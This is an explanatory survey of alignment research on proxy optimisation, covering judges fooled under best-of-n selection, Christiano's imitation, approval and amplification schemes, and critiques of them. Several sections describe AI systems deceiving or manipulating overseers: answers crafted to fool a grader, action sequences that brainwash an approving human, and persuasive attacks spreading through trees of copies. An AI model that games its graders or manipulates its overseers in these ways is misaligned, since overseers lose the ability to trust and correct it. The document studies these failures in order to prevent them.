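If a tester reads 100 answers from this model before the developer applies any selection, there is about a 90% chance that none of them fools the judge. In such a sample the judge's scores would look useful, correlating at about 0.7 with true value. Even across all the model's answers, including those that fool the judge, the correlation is about 0.47. So a proxy can be informative on average and still lead to terrible results when somebody selects hard for it.

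The tester would need to read about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fooling answer. If she found none, she could be fairly confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, but this wouldn't make best-of-1,000 safe. To keep the chance of a fooling winner below 1%, the rate would have to be below about one in 100,000, and showing that would take roughly 300,000 clean answers. The number of clean answers needed grows in proportion to n.

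Running the search during testing and inspecting the winners would take much less work. In the example, 63% of the winners would be bad when n is 1,000, so a tester would probably read one within the first few. But these are the answers that fool the judge, so to recognise a bad one she would need better judgement, more time or an independent check, such as running code instead of reading it.

Deployment can reveal rare failures even when nobody selects for them, because a popular model handles so many requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Their method estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, since even a query the model nearly always refuses may occasionally succeed. It then extrapolates from the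 ten riskiest test queries to the riskiest query expected in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

This method is better than assuming that a behaviour absent from a small test will stay absent, but it assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that risk grows smoothly from the queries tested to rarer ones. Jones and colleagues warn that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme cases. A search can also move the system away from the distribution that the testers sampled. In the example with the fooled judge, the bad answers form a separate group, so they can't be predicted from the scores of ordinary answers.

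### When harder optimisation does no harm

Without the fooling answers, the developer in the example could safely draw as many answers as she liked. The expected true value of the chosen answer would keep rising, from 0 with one draw to 2.3 with 1,000, though it would always be half the judge's score. Arbital credits Garrabrant with observing that selection works well in this kind of normal distribution, and says that nobody had convincingly set out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. For errors independent of the true value, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* later related those conditions to how common extreme errors are.

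Arbital hints at the conditions with an asymmetry between happiness and smiles. An AI that made people as happy as possible would also produce more smiles than usual, so true happiness scores fairly well when smiles are the proxy. But an AI that made as many smiles as possible might leave nobody to be happy and fill the world with microscopic smiley faces, which are worthless but score much better.

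John Wentworth's *Constructing Goodhart* argues that harm from optimising a proxy is surprisingly hard to produce in a simple model. If the proxy is the true objective plus unrelated noise, more optimisation still helps on average under a wide range of assumptions. Wentworth therefore looks for the harm in trade-offs, using the example of the Soviet factory that made huge numbers of tiny nails. Suppose the nails' value depends on their number, size and strength, but managers measure only the number. Adding machines raises the number without affecting size or strength, so the proxy is a good guide to how many machines to buy, but it is a bad guide to the shape of the mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails by making each one smaller.

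Even then, the harm depends on where the factory starts. If its mould is far too large, a smaller one will produce more nails and make them more useful. Wentworth expects most real organisations to have made the easy improvements already, so that improving one thing now means making another worse. At that point, making more nails must worsen their size or strength. This may still be worthwhile at first, for instance in a factory that makes a few needlessly perfect nails, but it becomes harmful if managers push far enough. On this account, the first round of optimisation on a crude system should be safer than later rounds.

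Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion in *All I know is Goodhart* about an agent that knows its proxy but not the true objective. The agent thinks each possible error in the proxy is as likely as its exact opposite. The errors therefore cancel out on average, and the agent does best by maximising the proxy.

People who worry about Goodhart's law, however, don't think the errors are symmetrical. Suppose the proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal a factory makes, and the true objective is the number of nails. The opposite error would mean wanting twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. Making as much metal as possible would serve that objective very well, but nobody has it. Armstrong proposes telling the agent that maximising the proxy would leave people worse off than some default course of action. That rules out many possible errors, and the agent should then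 usually do something other than maximise the proxy.

Readers doubted that this information would be enough. One pointed out that the agent could find another plan with a very high proxy score that the warning didn't cover. Another argued that when the proxy omits something that draws on the same limited supply as what it measures, as with the hospital's nurses, the right place to stop depends on the size of that supply. The agent can't learn that size from a general warning about Goodhart's law.

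Another objection to *Optimization Amplifies* is that people already live with strong optimisation by others. They compete, bargain and sometimes try to cheat each other, yet they keep each other in check fairly well without a deep understanding of how minds work. Perhaps they could continue to do so as AI systems gradually become more capable. The objector accepted that Garrabrant's argument applied to a superintelligence vastly smarter than humans, but doubted that the systems people deploy would look like a single agent pursuing one fixed set of preferences.

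A defender of Garrabrant replied that securing software against human attackers already takes similar care, and that the main difference is how much harm a failure does. Checks between people also work partly because nobody is far more capable than everybody else, and because a society usually survives its failures and can correct them. If people can still correct AI systems' failures in this way, they may not need Garrabrant's standard of understanding. Garrabrant's argument is strongest for a system that can find flaws faster than people can notice and repair them.

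## 2014 to 2018: imitating humans as a way to avoid maximising

If strong search finds the flaws in any score, one response is to build a system that doesn't search for high scores. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was at OpenAI by 2018, developed several proposals of this kind. The simplest, which he discusses in *Against mimicry*, is a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it.

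A system that only imitates a person has no score to push to an extreme. A person asked for a report on a town's water supply would read for a few days, write up her findings and stop. A system that maximised the report's expected rating would always have some reason to continue, since one more test might raise the rating slightly. A perfect imitation of the person would stop when she would, and the KL divergence between its behaviour and hers would be zero.

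According to *Against mimicry*, the copycat's main safety advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. But it can't do the job better than its user, and people want AI for tasks that nobody can do well. Christiano's other proposals tried to remove this limit without bringing back the dangers of maximisation.

### Approval-directed agents

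In December 2014 Christiano described an agent, Arthur, that works for a human overseer, Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur still maximises something, so this isn't pure imitation. But Hugh rates the action in advance, using his own understanding of it, and Arthur doesn't try to make Hugh give high ratings. In chess, for example, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if better ones exist.

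Christiano expected this design to fail more gently than one with a mistaken goal. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would behave carelessly too, and people would soon notice. An agent with a mistaken goal would have a reason to hide the mistake.

Hugh's ratings can still mislead Arthur. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur will drive across, because crossing has a 99% chance of being best. Hugh could prevent this by giving a safe detour 0.995 even when the bridge is sound. Crossing would still have an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur would take the detour.

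One reader objected that Arthur's search would find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashed Hugh into approving. A reply pointed out that this requires Arthur to search over whole sequences, and that rating one small action at a time leaves fewer options to search. Hugh should also be smarter than the process that generates the options. But the reply conceded that even a simple generator will find actions that Hugh misjudges if it searches long enough.

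### Humans consulting HCH

Hugh therefore needs to be better at judging than Arthur is at searching. *Approval-directed bootstrapping* proposes letting Hugh consult Arthur while he decides on a rating. A person who thinks for a long time with help can oversee an agent slightly smarter than himself. That agent can help him oversee a slightly smarter one, and so on.

In January 2016 Christiano named the idealised form of this process *HCH*, for "humans consulting HCH", a self-referring acronym that Yudkowsky had suggested. He imagined a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if Hugh could consult the machine. Hugh can then pass parts of his question to a copy of himself, who can pass smaller parts to further copies. Christiano thought HCH had plenty of problems but was the best precise definition then available of a person's enlightened judgement.

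Nobody can run an endless tree of people, so Christiano defined versions that a computer could approximate. One uses an algorithm to predict what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. Another uses reinforcement learning to maximise the evaluation given by a person who can consult the system. He guessed that the maximising version could probably be as capable as its underlying algorithm and that the predicting version probably couldn't. If he was right, a developer who wanted the most capable system would have a reason to choose maximisation.

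### One question through two rounds

*Iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA) is a way to approximate HCH through training. *Amplification* gives a person many copies of the current model to consult, and *distillation* trains a new model to reproduce the group's answers quickly. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising the scheme, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Its neural network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations improved on them, and the network learned to predict the search's choices.

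*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of using such a scheme to judge which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. A person's unaided judgement may be poor, and data on long-term results would take about ten years to arrive. Suppose the developer first trains a model, A[0], to answer questions as Hugh would after an hour's work.

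In the first round, Hugh asks one copy of A[0] which design is more useful, a second which costs less, and a third what could go wrong with each. Each copy returns what Hugh would have written after an hour on its question alone. Hugh then weighs the three answers, which involves value judgements such as how much money a shorter wait is worth. He does the same for many other questions, and the developer trains A[1] to predict his final answers directly.

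In the second round, Hugh puts the same three questions to copies of A[1]. A[0] had an hour to cover everything when it compared costs, whereas A[1] gives roughly the answer Hugh would have reached with three assistants: one looking up the construction costs of similar projects, one estimating maintenance and one assessing the disruption to residents. Hugh combines the improved answers, and the developer trains A[2] to predict the result.

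If training copied everything perfectly, A[1] would reproduce the work of four people, Hugh and three assistants. A[2] would reproduce the work of 13, because each of Hugh's three assistants would have three of their own. After ten rounds the number would be 88,573, though the model would still answer without running the whole tree of assistants.

Mistakes can accumulate in the same way. If each of the 13 people had a 1% chance of making a mistake that ruined the final answer, there would be about an 88% chance that nobody ruined it. With 88,573 people, someone almost certainly would unless they checked one another's work.

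*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* lists three conditions that seem necessary for the scheme to work. The first two are that neither distillation nor amplification introduces misaligned optimisation, meaning optimisation for something the overseers don't want. The third is that at least some people can keep improving their results by delegating, without reaching a limit.

### Four places where optimisation can return

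Training the imitator is itself a search that adjusts the model until its outputs match recorded human behaviour as closely as possible. That match is a proxy for acting as the person would in new situations. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that human decisions come from something like planning, so a model that imitates them well has probably learned to plan too. Whether such a planner might have hidden goals of its own is a separate dispute. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject the arguments that an advanced imitator would threaten human extinction.

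Fitting can also go wrong in a simpler way when the machine can't match the person exactly. *Against mimicry* describes a person who stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot can knock the blocks over just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them. By several natural measures, the best imitation is a robot that always knocks the blocks over. Its KL divergence from the person is ln 20, or about 3 nats, while any chance of stacking them slowly makes the divergence infinite because the person never does that. This robot is useless, even though it is guaranteed never to do anything the person wouldn't do. The same guarantee rules out the slow, successful stacking that developers would want.

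Even perfect copies of a careful person can, as a group, put optimisation pressure on that person's judgement. Suppose one in a thousand of Hugh's plans contains a serious mistake that he finds especially convincing. If he asks 1,000 copies of himself for a plan and keeps the one that looks best, he will probably choose a flawed one, like the judge who was fooled by one answer in a thousand. Each copy has acted as Hugh normally would, but picking the best-looking of their plans amounts to running best-of-1,000 on Hugh's own judgement.

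An imitation of a person can also run search software. A chemist might use a program to score a billion molecules and synthesise the one that scores highest, which applies about 30 bits of selection to whatever the program measures. A faithful copy of the chemist would do the same. This is no more dangerous than the chemist's own work, except that copies may work faster and in far greater numbers. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* presents safety as a hope that depends on developers also building components such as search in a way that preserves alignment.

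Finally, developers can optimise the outputs. They might draw many answers from the imitator and keep the best, or use the amplified group to score answers and train the next model to maximise the scores. Christiano and colleagues trained their models to predict the group's answers, but suspected that many important applications would involve learning a reward function from the group and maximising that instead. A reader of *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* considered the imitation version safe and the reward version unsafe, and asked that they have different names. The request was sensible because the reward version makes the group's judgement a proxy again. The group may be a much better judge than one person, but training pushes the new model to find whatever errors remain.

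### Yudkowsky's challenge and Christiano's replies

In 2018 Yudkowsky published a long critique of the proposal, with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky granted that exact imitation would avoid a serious problem. If an AI writes a program to solve Rubik's Cubes, a tester can easily check that the program solves them, but will struggle to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send phone signals. Training the AI for good test results doesn't rule out such hidden behaviour, but exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would, because the programmer wouldn't have included it.

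Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could get an exact imitation. It is harder to build a Go program whose play a scholar can't tell apart from that of Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century player, than to build one that beats him. People are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, an AI that could reproduce everything a person might write in a day would probably need to be smarter than the person. Developers would then need a powerful, trustworthy AI before they could start on a scheme meant to produce one.

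They could settle for a rougher copy, but Yudkowsky said its safety would depend on how it differed from the original. A copy that was exactly like Christiano but slightly less clever would probably be fine. If the only requirement was that people couldn't tell the copy from the original, it could do any harm that people couldn't detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach didn't depend on it. He hoped to train imperfect copies that made plenty of mistakes without optimising for anything harmful. This would require a smarter overseer with some view of the model's reasoning, and methods for finding the situations in which the model would behave worst. Christiano said he would be largely convinced that his approach would fail if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible. An imperfect copy, unlike a perfect one, can't be assumed safe just because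 it is a copy. Somebody has to verify that it contains no harmful optimisation, and in 2018 nobody had a reliable way to do that.

The other main dispute was about combining the copies. Yudkowsky compared the scheme to the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies by following written rules for manipulating symbols. The replies don't reflect the man's opinions, because he doesn't know what they mean. Similarly, thousands of decent people who each spent a day on a fragment of a problem might produce a design that none of them understood. Their decency couldn't guide the design if none of them could tell whether it was meant for good or evil. Yudkowsky asked how people who could learn only algebra in a day could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were blindly operating a larger mind.

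Christiano replied that he had never assumed a group of aligned parts would be aligned. In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, so he aimed to start with weak agents free of harmful optimisation and combine them without adding any. He accepted that aligned agents could still carry out unaligned optimisation together, which would bring back the original problem. Yudkowsky's argument shows that aligned parts are not enough, but it doesn't show that every way of dividing up work hides its purpose. Hugh can read and question the three answers about the transit designs. It is much less clear that he could do this for a problem whose parts make sense only to someone who understands the whole.

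Christiano thought they disagreed mostly about whether people can break difficult thinking into manageable pieces, and suggested testing this on concrete tasks. He wasn't confident about this part of his programme either, writing in *Capability amplification* that it "appears to be less tractable than the other research problems I've outlined".

In October 2018 Christiano and colleagues reported experiments on five small computational tasks. In one, a fixed rule shuffles 64 items, and the model must predict where an item ends up after a given number of shuffles. Amplification breaks a question about 32 shuffles into two smaller ones, first where 16 shuffles take the item, then where another 16 take it from there. It learned all five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples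 of how to break up a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

The training loop was therefore stable on these tasks, even though nobody gave the model the right answers to the main questions. But the experiments used a hand-written algorithm in place of Hugh, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results didn't show whether people can break interesting real-world problems into parts. The algorithm was also designed to divide each question soundly, so the experiments couldn't test what happens when the person at the top finds a wrong answer convincing.

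## 2016 to 2022: from listed failures of imitation schemes to a general argument

Consulting more copies of a careful person corrects some of his mistakes but repeats others. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of his copies could outvote the one who felt that urge. But if a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the group, it would also persuade every copy who read it. Christiano calls an input that reliably has this effect an attack. *Security amplification* is his name for the problem of combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

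From 2016 onwards, Christiano and others described several ways HCH, the tree of people consulting copies of themselves, could fail, and proposed patches. David Udell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, collected many of these in a 2022 paper. He concluded that the problem was real but a combination of patches could solve it. His readers were less sure, partly because patches are easiest to design for failures someone has already thought of.

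### Inputs that change a person's aims

Udell was mainly concerned with questions that would lead a copy of the researcher to abandon his original goals and start misleading the others. Political manifestos show that some texts can do this to some people. Udell thought developers could largely avoid the problem by choosing a level-headed person and recording him only while he did serious research.

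Threats worry him more. Suppose Hugh, the person being copied, runs a theorem prover to check one of his models. The prover returns a valid proof that somebody will simulate many copies of him and torture them forever unless he answers as instructed. If he can't find an error, he may give in, however sensible he is. Nobody has encountered a convincing threat of this kind yet, but a huge tree of copies would consider many more ideas than people have.

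One patch is to limit the length of messages between copies, which William Saunders discussed in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). If an argument needs several pages to corrupt someone, a copy it has corrupted can't pass it on in a sentence. According to Udell, Christiano thought that only very short messages, of about six common words, were guaranteed to be safe. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10¹⁸ possible strings of six, so nobody could test them all.

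Short messages also require the copies to work on small fragments. In 2016 Christiano gave the example of an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". One copy could look at the word "playing" and answer questions about it, while others did the same for the remaining words. The group might then work out what the phrase means without any copy reading the whole phrase. Christiano later added that dividing the work this way can't provide security on its own.

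One of Udell's readers pointed out that a short message only has to make the recipient ask a follow-up question, because the next message can then continue the persuasion. Another objection is that the tree as a whole could misbehave even if nobody in it were corrupted. Attackers can sometimes take over a program by making it run its own harmless instructions in a different order, and a carefully chosen input might do something similar to a tree of honest copies.

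### Ideas that spread because they persuade

John Wentworth describes a failure that can happen without an attacker. A copy far down the tree ignores his question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and gives an argument. If the argument is persuasive, the copy above him passes it on, whether or not it is correct. In a very large tree this happens many times, and the copies at each level must choose which messages to pass up. The messages that reach the top have been repeatedly selected for persuasiveness, even though every copy was trying to help.

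Charlie Steiner, another writer on AI safety, thinks the patterns to worry about are ones that repair themselves. A string of flashing lights that brainwashed people into passing it on would be fragile, because one small copying error could ruin it. A pattern built from ordinary human habits would be sturdier. Suppose Hugh tends to answer slightly more cautiously than a question calls for. His copies may write cautious instructions to one another, and a copy that receives a bold answer may take its boldness as a warning sign and add caveats. The tree of copies could then settle on "more research is needed" for almost every question. Steiner thinks changing the setup may break such patterns more easily than it would remove every input that could fool someone.

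To address both problems, a second copy reads the record of each copy's work, looks for signs that he has gone astray, and removes his contribution if necessary. This roughly doubles the work. Saunders also suggested that two AI assistants could debate whether a question was too manipulative for a copy to read. But as one of Udell's readers objected, an assistant wins such a debate by convincing the judge by whatever means work, so the debate itself could be manipulative.

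### Searches that a person can start but not judge

Copies of Hugh can run search software that may go through ideas very unlike those people usually have. Udell argues that human thinking is an inefficient way to produce corrupting texts, since people have produced few of them in all of history. That record is no reassurance about an automated search over every possible text or computer program. Hugh could start such a search in a minute and then be unable to tell whether its best result was brilliant or merely good at convincing him.

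Udell's patch is a rulebook that Hugh follows while developers record his work, so that the model learns to follow it too. The rulebook would forbid unconstrained searches and might tell Hugh to decline questions about politics or decision theory (the study of rational choice), where he might come across threats. Udell hopes that ruling out large areas will let the designers avoid dangers they haven't individually foreseen.

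One reader asked whether this meant giving up on AI help with moral and political progress. Udell replied that it did, at least until the tree had helped to build a better system. Another reader doubted that the model would always obey the book. A new situation might offer a stronger reason to break a rule than any in the training examples, and those examples wouldn't determine how the model responded.

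### The argument behind the examples

These cases suggest a more general argument about schemes that imitate people:

1. To do what people can't, such a scheme has to examine more candidate ideas than people have.
2. Human judgement is reliable only for ideas similar to those people have already met.
3. When copies of a person choose among candidates, they favour the ones that sway his judgement, whether or not these are good.
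4. Patches protect against the kinds of failure that designers know about.
5. Failures that nobody has listed should therefore become more common as the search grows.

A scheme can exceed human ability without meeting the first condition. When Hugh divides the transit question among three assistants, they do more work than he could alone, but he doesn't ask them for rival answers and keep the best. Some jobs mainly need more hours, a better memory or faster arithmetic. The premise is much more convincing for research. Udell hopes to give HCH whatever remains of the AI safety problem. Nobody knows the solution, so the copies would have to consider many ideas that fail.

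People can reject some of these ideas without relying on human judgement. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof, and an experiment can show that a drug doesn't work. One commenter asked Wentworth whether a tree of scientists with laboratories would be less vulnerable to persuasive mistakes. That seems likely for questions they could test quickly. The argument applies best to problems for which nobody has an independent test.

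The premise about familiar ideas is too strong if it refers to whole ideas. A mathematician can check a proof of a theorem nobody had imagined, because each step is of a familiar kind. Security amplification is an attempt to do the same for other questions by dividing an unfamiliar question until every piece is familiar.

*Universality and security amplification* tries to make this precise. Christiano imagines a process that generates questions at random, using any strategy he might think of that isn't actively malicious. If the process produces a question Q with probability µ(Q), the question's complexity is

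k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, this is the number of bits of selection needed to find the question. Christiano hopes that the simplest attack on a person is more complex than any question too simple to divide further. If so, a group could answer any harder question by dividing it into simpler ones, without showing anyone an attack.

For this to work, dividing a question must produce simpler ones. Half the time, Christiano's process chooses a random question and then a random subquestion of it. The same subquestion can come from different questions. For example, "When did it happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. If every question has N subquestions, the probability of a subquestion is at least the total probability of all the questions it could have come from, divided by 2N. When N is 16, dividing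 by 32 adds 5 bits of complexity, so the subquestion is simpler than the original if it leaves out more than about 5 bits of information about which question it came from.

Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions (about 27 bits) contained no attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer. He would feel unsafe assuming the same of about 10³⁰ questions (about 100 bits), and he didn't know where in that range attacks would start to appear. These figures are his intuitions, but he thought a team of testers could check the lower one.

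Selection would make a test that found no attacks less reassuring. After finding none in 100 million random questions, testers could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 3 in 100 million. But Christiano suspected that "a little bit of selection pressure" would turn up attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often. With a 1,000-fold increase, a rate of 3 in 100 million would become about one in 33,000.

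Division also removes some abilities. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, gave the example of translation. People who each see a few words of a French sentence can't translate it as well as one person who reads all of it. After enough rounds, Christiano wrote, the group might know no French and have to consult a dictionary. He thought this might be acceptable if the group could still learn to use outside sources of knowledge, but it was an open question whether such a limited group could become arbitrarily capable.

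Dai also challenged Wentworth's defence of the premise that copies would favour persuasive ideas. Wentworth had relied on experience with human organisations, where people have different interests and good coordinators are expensive. But copies of one person would share his values, and developers could add coordinators cheaply. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Even well-meaning people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, which makes those answers more likely to spread. His reply shows that shared goals aren't enough to prevent the problem, but neither he nor Dai had evidence of how bad it would be in a tree of copies.

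The responses to Udell's paper support the premise about patches. One reader asked what would happen if somebody outside the tree used an AI system to write a message that looked harmless but led the copies to generate an attack themselves. Udell said he had assumed that no such outsiders existed yet.

Another reader described a failure in which nobody's values change. Suppose Hugh knows that answering "42" will save the world and that any other answer will doom it. A faithful copy of Hugh would then answer "42" even if asked for the capital of France. The example is contrived, but a copy with vastly more resources than the original could have many new reasons to ignore a question or mislead the person who asked it, even if the original was honest.

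However, some patches don't depend on a list of known failures. A six-word limit blocks every idea that needs more than six words, including ones nobody has thought of. It also blocks useful ideas, and Udell expected a fully patched tree to be too slow and limited to compete with other AI systems. The general argument therefore leaves open whether developers can make such a scheme safe, but suggests that they can block unknown failures only by giving up some of the ability they wanted, unless a safeguard can recognise new failures when they occur.

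### Exposure and selection

Meeting more bad ideas doesn't necessarily make the final answer worse, as a simple model shows. Suppose each copy of Hugh consults three others, down to some bottom level where one answer in a million contains a bad idea. Each copy above that level passes on a bad idea it receives with a fixed probability.

| Levels below the top | Bad ideas at the bottom | Expected to reach the top if copies pass on 20% | Expected to reach the top if copies pass on 60% |
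|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.000000006 | 0.0004 |
| 20 | 3,500 | 0.00000000004 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 206 million | 0.0000000000002 | 46 |

Adding a level to the tree triples the number of bad ideas at the bottom, but gives each one another chance to be dropped. If copies pass on 20% of bad ideas, the expected number reaching the top is multiplied by 3 × 0.2, or 0.6, so a larger tree is safer. If they pass on 60%, it is multiplied by 1.8, so a larger tree is more dangerous. Adding levels increases the danger only when copies pass on more than a third of bad ideas.

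Bad ideas also differ in how persuasive they are. Suppose each of Hugh's copies would pass on most bad ideas 20% of the time, but one bad idea in 1,000 is so persuasive that a copy would pass it on 60% of the time. In a tree with ten levels, about 98% of the bad ideas that reach the top are the persuasive ones. Someone who inspected a sample from the bottom would probably conclude that the copies were good at rejecting bad ideas, because she would rarely see a persuasive one.

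The model doesn't cover how much harm a bad idea does, which depends on what people do with the answer. Copies select ideas that are persuasive, which aren't necessarily harmful. The winning idea may be a popular mistake about the cost of repairing buses, or it may even be true. A flaw in the design of a powerful AI system could do far more damage than a flaw in a transit plan, and people would be more likely to give the AI design to a very large tree. Larger trees could therefore be both more likely to fail and more harmful when they do, but the greater harm would come from the tasks people chose for them.

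### Can safeguards grow faster than the danger?

In January 2019 Christiano described a version of HCH that checks its own work. After a copy produces an answer, a filter looks for the best argument that something went wrong along the way, then checks whether that argument is good enough to reject the answer. It does this three times and takes a majority vote. If the answer fails, the tree returns a special symbol instead. The filter uses the same kind of tree, so it can become more capable as the tree grows.

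The plan depends on an idea called *universality*. *Towards formalizing universality* aims to define when a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. If a harmful process had developed among Hugh's copies, it would presumably contain some information about why its own plan would succeed. A universal tree would have that information too, so the filter could use it to catch the process.

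Several independent checks can make random failures much rarer. Suppose one computation in a million goes wrong, and each check fails once in 100,000 times because it takes ten times as much work. The chance that at least two of three independent checks fail is about 3 in 10 billion. But if Hugh falls for an argument every time he reads it, all three checks may fail, because they rely on copies of him. Christiano hoped that only a small part of a computation could be harmful, and that checkers could examine it without exposing themselves to an attack.

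Udell uses this work to make a broader reply to the general argument. Udell argues that safeguards should make better use of extra computing power than most harmful inputs do, because designers build safeguards for a purpose while most harmful inputs arise by accident. The tree should therefore become safer as it grows. In the model above, adding levels would start to help once inspection ensured that copies passed on less than a third of bad ideas.

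But this would have to hold for every kind of bad idea, including the rare ones that are best at getting past inspectors. A larger tree produces more of those. The reply also assumes that accidental pressure is relatively weak. Evolution produced human beings without a designer, and one of Christiano's reasons for proposing the filter was that selection among the ideas of 10¹⁰⁰ copies could be much stronger than evolution. Udell's comparison also doesn't cover deliberate attacks on the tree by outsiders.

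Universality has a further weakness as a defence against persuasion. The proposed definition depends on whether we would trust the tree's beliefs over those of the simpler computation. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the proposal, noted that this doesn't rule out arguments that are convincing but invalid. Christiano apparently hoped to restrict the copies to inputs on which their judgement was secure, but that again requires knowing which inputs those are.

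### Does the problem belong to a particular design?

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that some of these problems come from a poor choice of design. He was criticising systems in which one part proposes plans, another grades them, and the proposer aims only for a high grade. Such a proposer searches for plans that will fool the grader, however good the grader is. In one of Turner's examples, the grader is made of amplified humans who spend 5,000 years considering each plan. He argued that some possible plan would contain a long list of actions that impaired the people reading it and made them return an enormous score.

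He compared two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One comes to care about working hard, while the other cares only about choosing plans that his mother would rate highly. At first they behave alike. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which makes her overrate any plan that involves spending time near him, so the child puts less effort into schoolwork and more into being near the gym teacher. As he becomes cleverer, he finds stranger errors in her judgement, which the first child has no reason to look for.

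Turner accepted that ordinary choices involve a mild form of the same problem. If he were in a bad mood while considering one of three research projects, he might wrongly reject it, but he wouldn't expect the mistake to be fatal. The danger becomes extreme when a system searches an enormous range of plans for the one with the highest grade. He thought developers should look for designs that avoid this kind of search instead of trying to build a grader that nothing can fool.

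Imitation may seem to be such a design. A faithful copy of Hugh cares about what Hugh cares about, and Hugh doesn't spend his day looking for words that would confuse his colleagues. Turner's objection therefore gives a reason to think a single copy is much safer than a planner that maximises Hugh's approval. It is less reassuring about a tree of copies, because the selection Wentworth describes can happen even if no copy wants approval.

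Turner's argument also leaves open how developers could reliably produce the first child. He was criticising systems that aim at a grader's approval when they act, not the use of grades in training. But the two children behave alike while they are young, so a developer who could see only their behaviour might not know which one she had trained. And if solving a problem requires examining a billion unfamiliar ideas, even a system that cares about the right things needs a way to tell which ones are good.

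## 2020 to 2025: what the theorems say about more pressure

The hospital planner, the fooled judge and the tree of copies are examples, which can't show how general the problem is. In 2020, researchers began to prove theorems about when extra pressure on a proxy lowers the true objective. Their results depend heavily on the kind of mistake in the proxy.

### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) generalised the hospital problem. In its model, people value L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each one. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so once C reaches zero, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. A robot receives a fixed proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and it gradually changes the world until the proxy score approaches its maximum.

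The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The designers measure only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the proxy score rises, the system can pass through a state where all four are 5, for the best possible total of 20. It ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for diversity and well-being, a total of 14.1.

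The loss can be much larger. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any number u, completely optimising any such proxy brings utility down to u or lower, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They assume that, for every u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set.

The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among those worth at least u. From there, the robot could take a little from an attribute the proxy omits and use what that frees to increase one it includes. The new state would have a higher score than any state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. A robot that gets close enough to the highest possible score therefore ends up in a state worth less than u.

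Suppose utility is x + y, where the proxy includes x but not y, and the constraint is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. Utility is highest at x = y = 0. From there, the robot can raise x only by lowering y. It can gain less than ln 2, or about 0.69, in x, but y falls without limit as x approaches that bound. When x is 0.5, y is about −1.0, and when x is 0.69, y is about −5.1.

The condition on the set means roughly that moving the world very far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is likely when people value each extra unit of something less the more they have. The omitted attribute's minimum possible value must also be low. In the content example, pushing diversity below zero frees no resources, so the loss stops at 14.1. The theorem describes where optimisation ends, so it doesn't rule out a long period of improvement first.

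Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two ways to optimise a proxy safely. The robot can keep every omitted attribute constant while it optimises a suitable proxy, or people can keep replacing the proxy. If the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly, a proxy made of the attributes people currently care about most guarantees a small improvement, after which they may need a new one. If the robot might waste resources, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately.

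A proxy that includes every attribute can still lead to a bad outcome if it trades them off at the wrong rate. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. It may still buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many bad meals as possible if it gives too little weight to satisfaction. The researchers prove that when the possible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to the worst of the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling.

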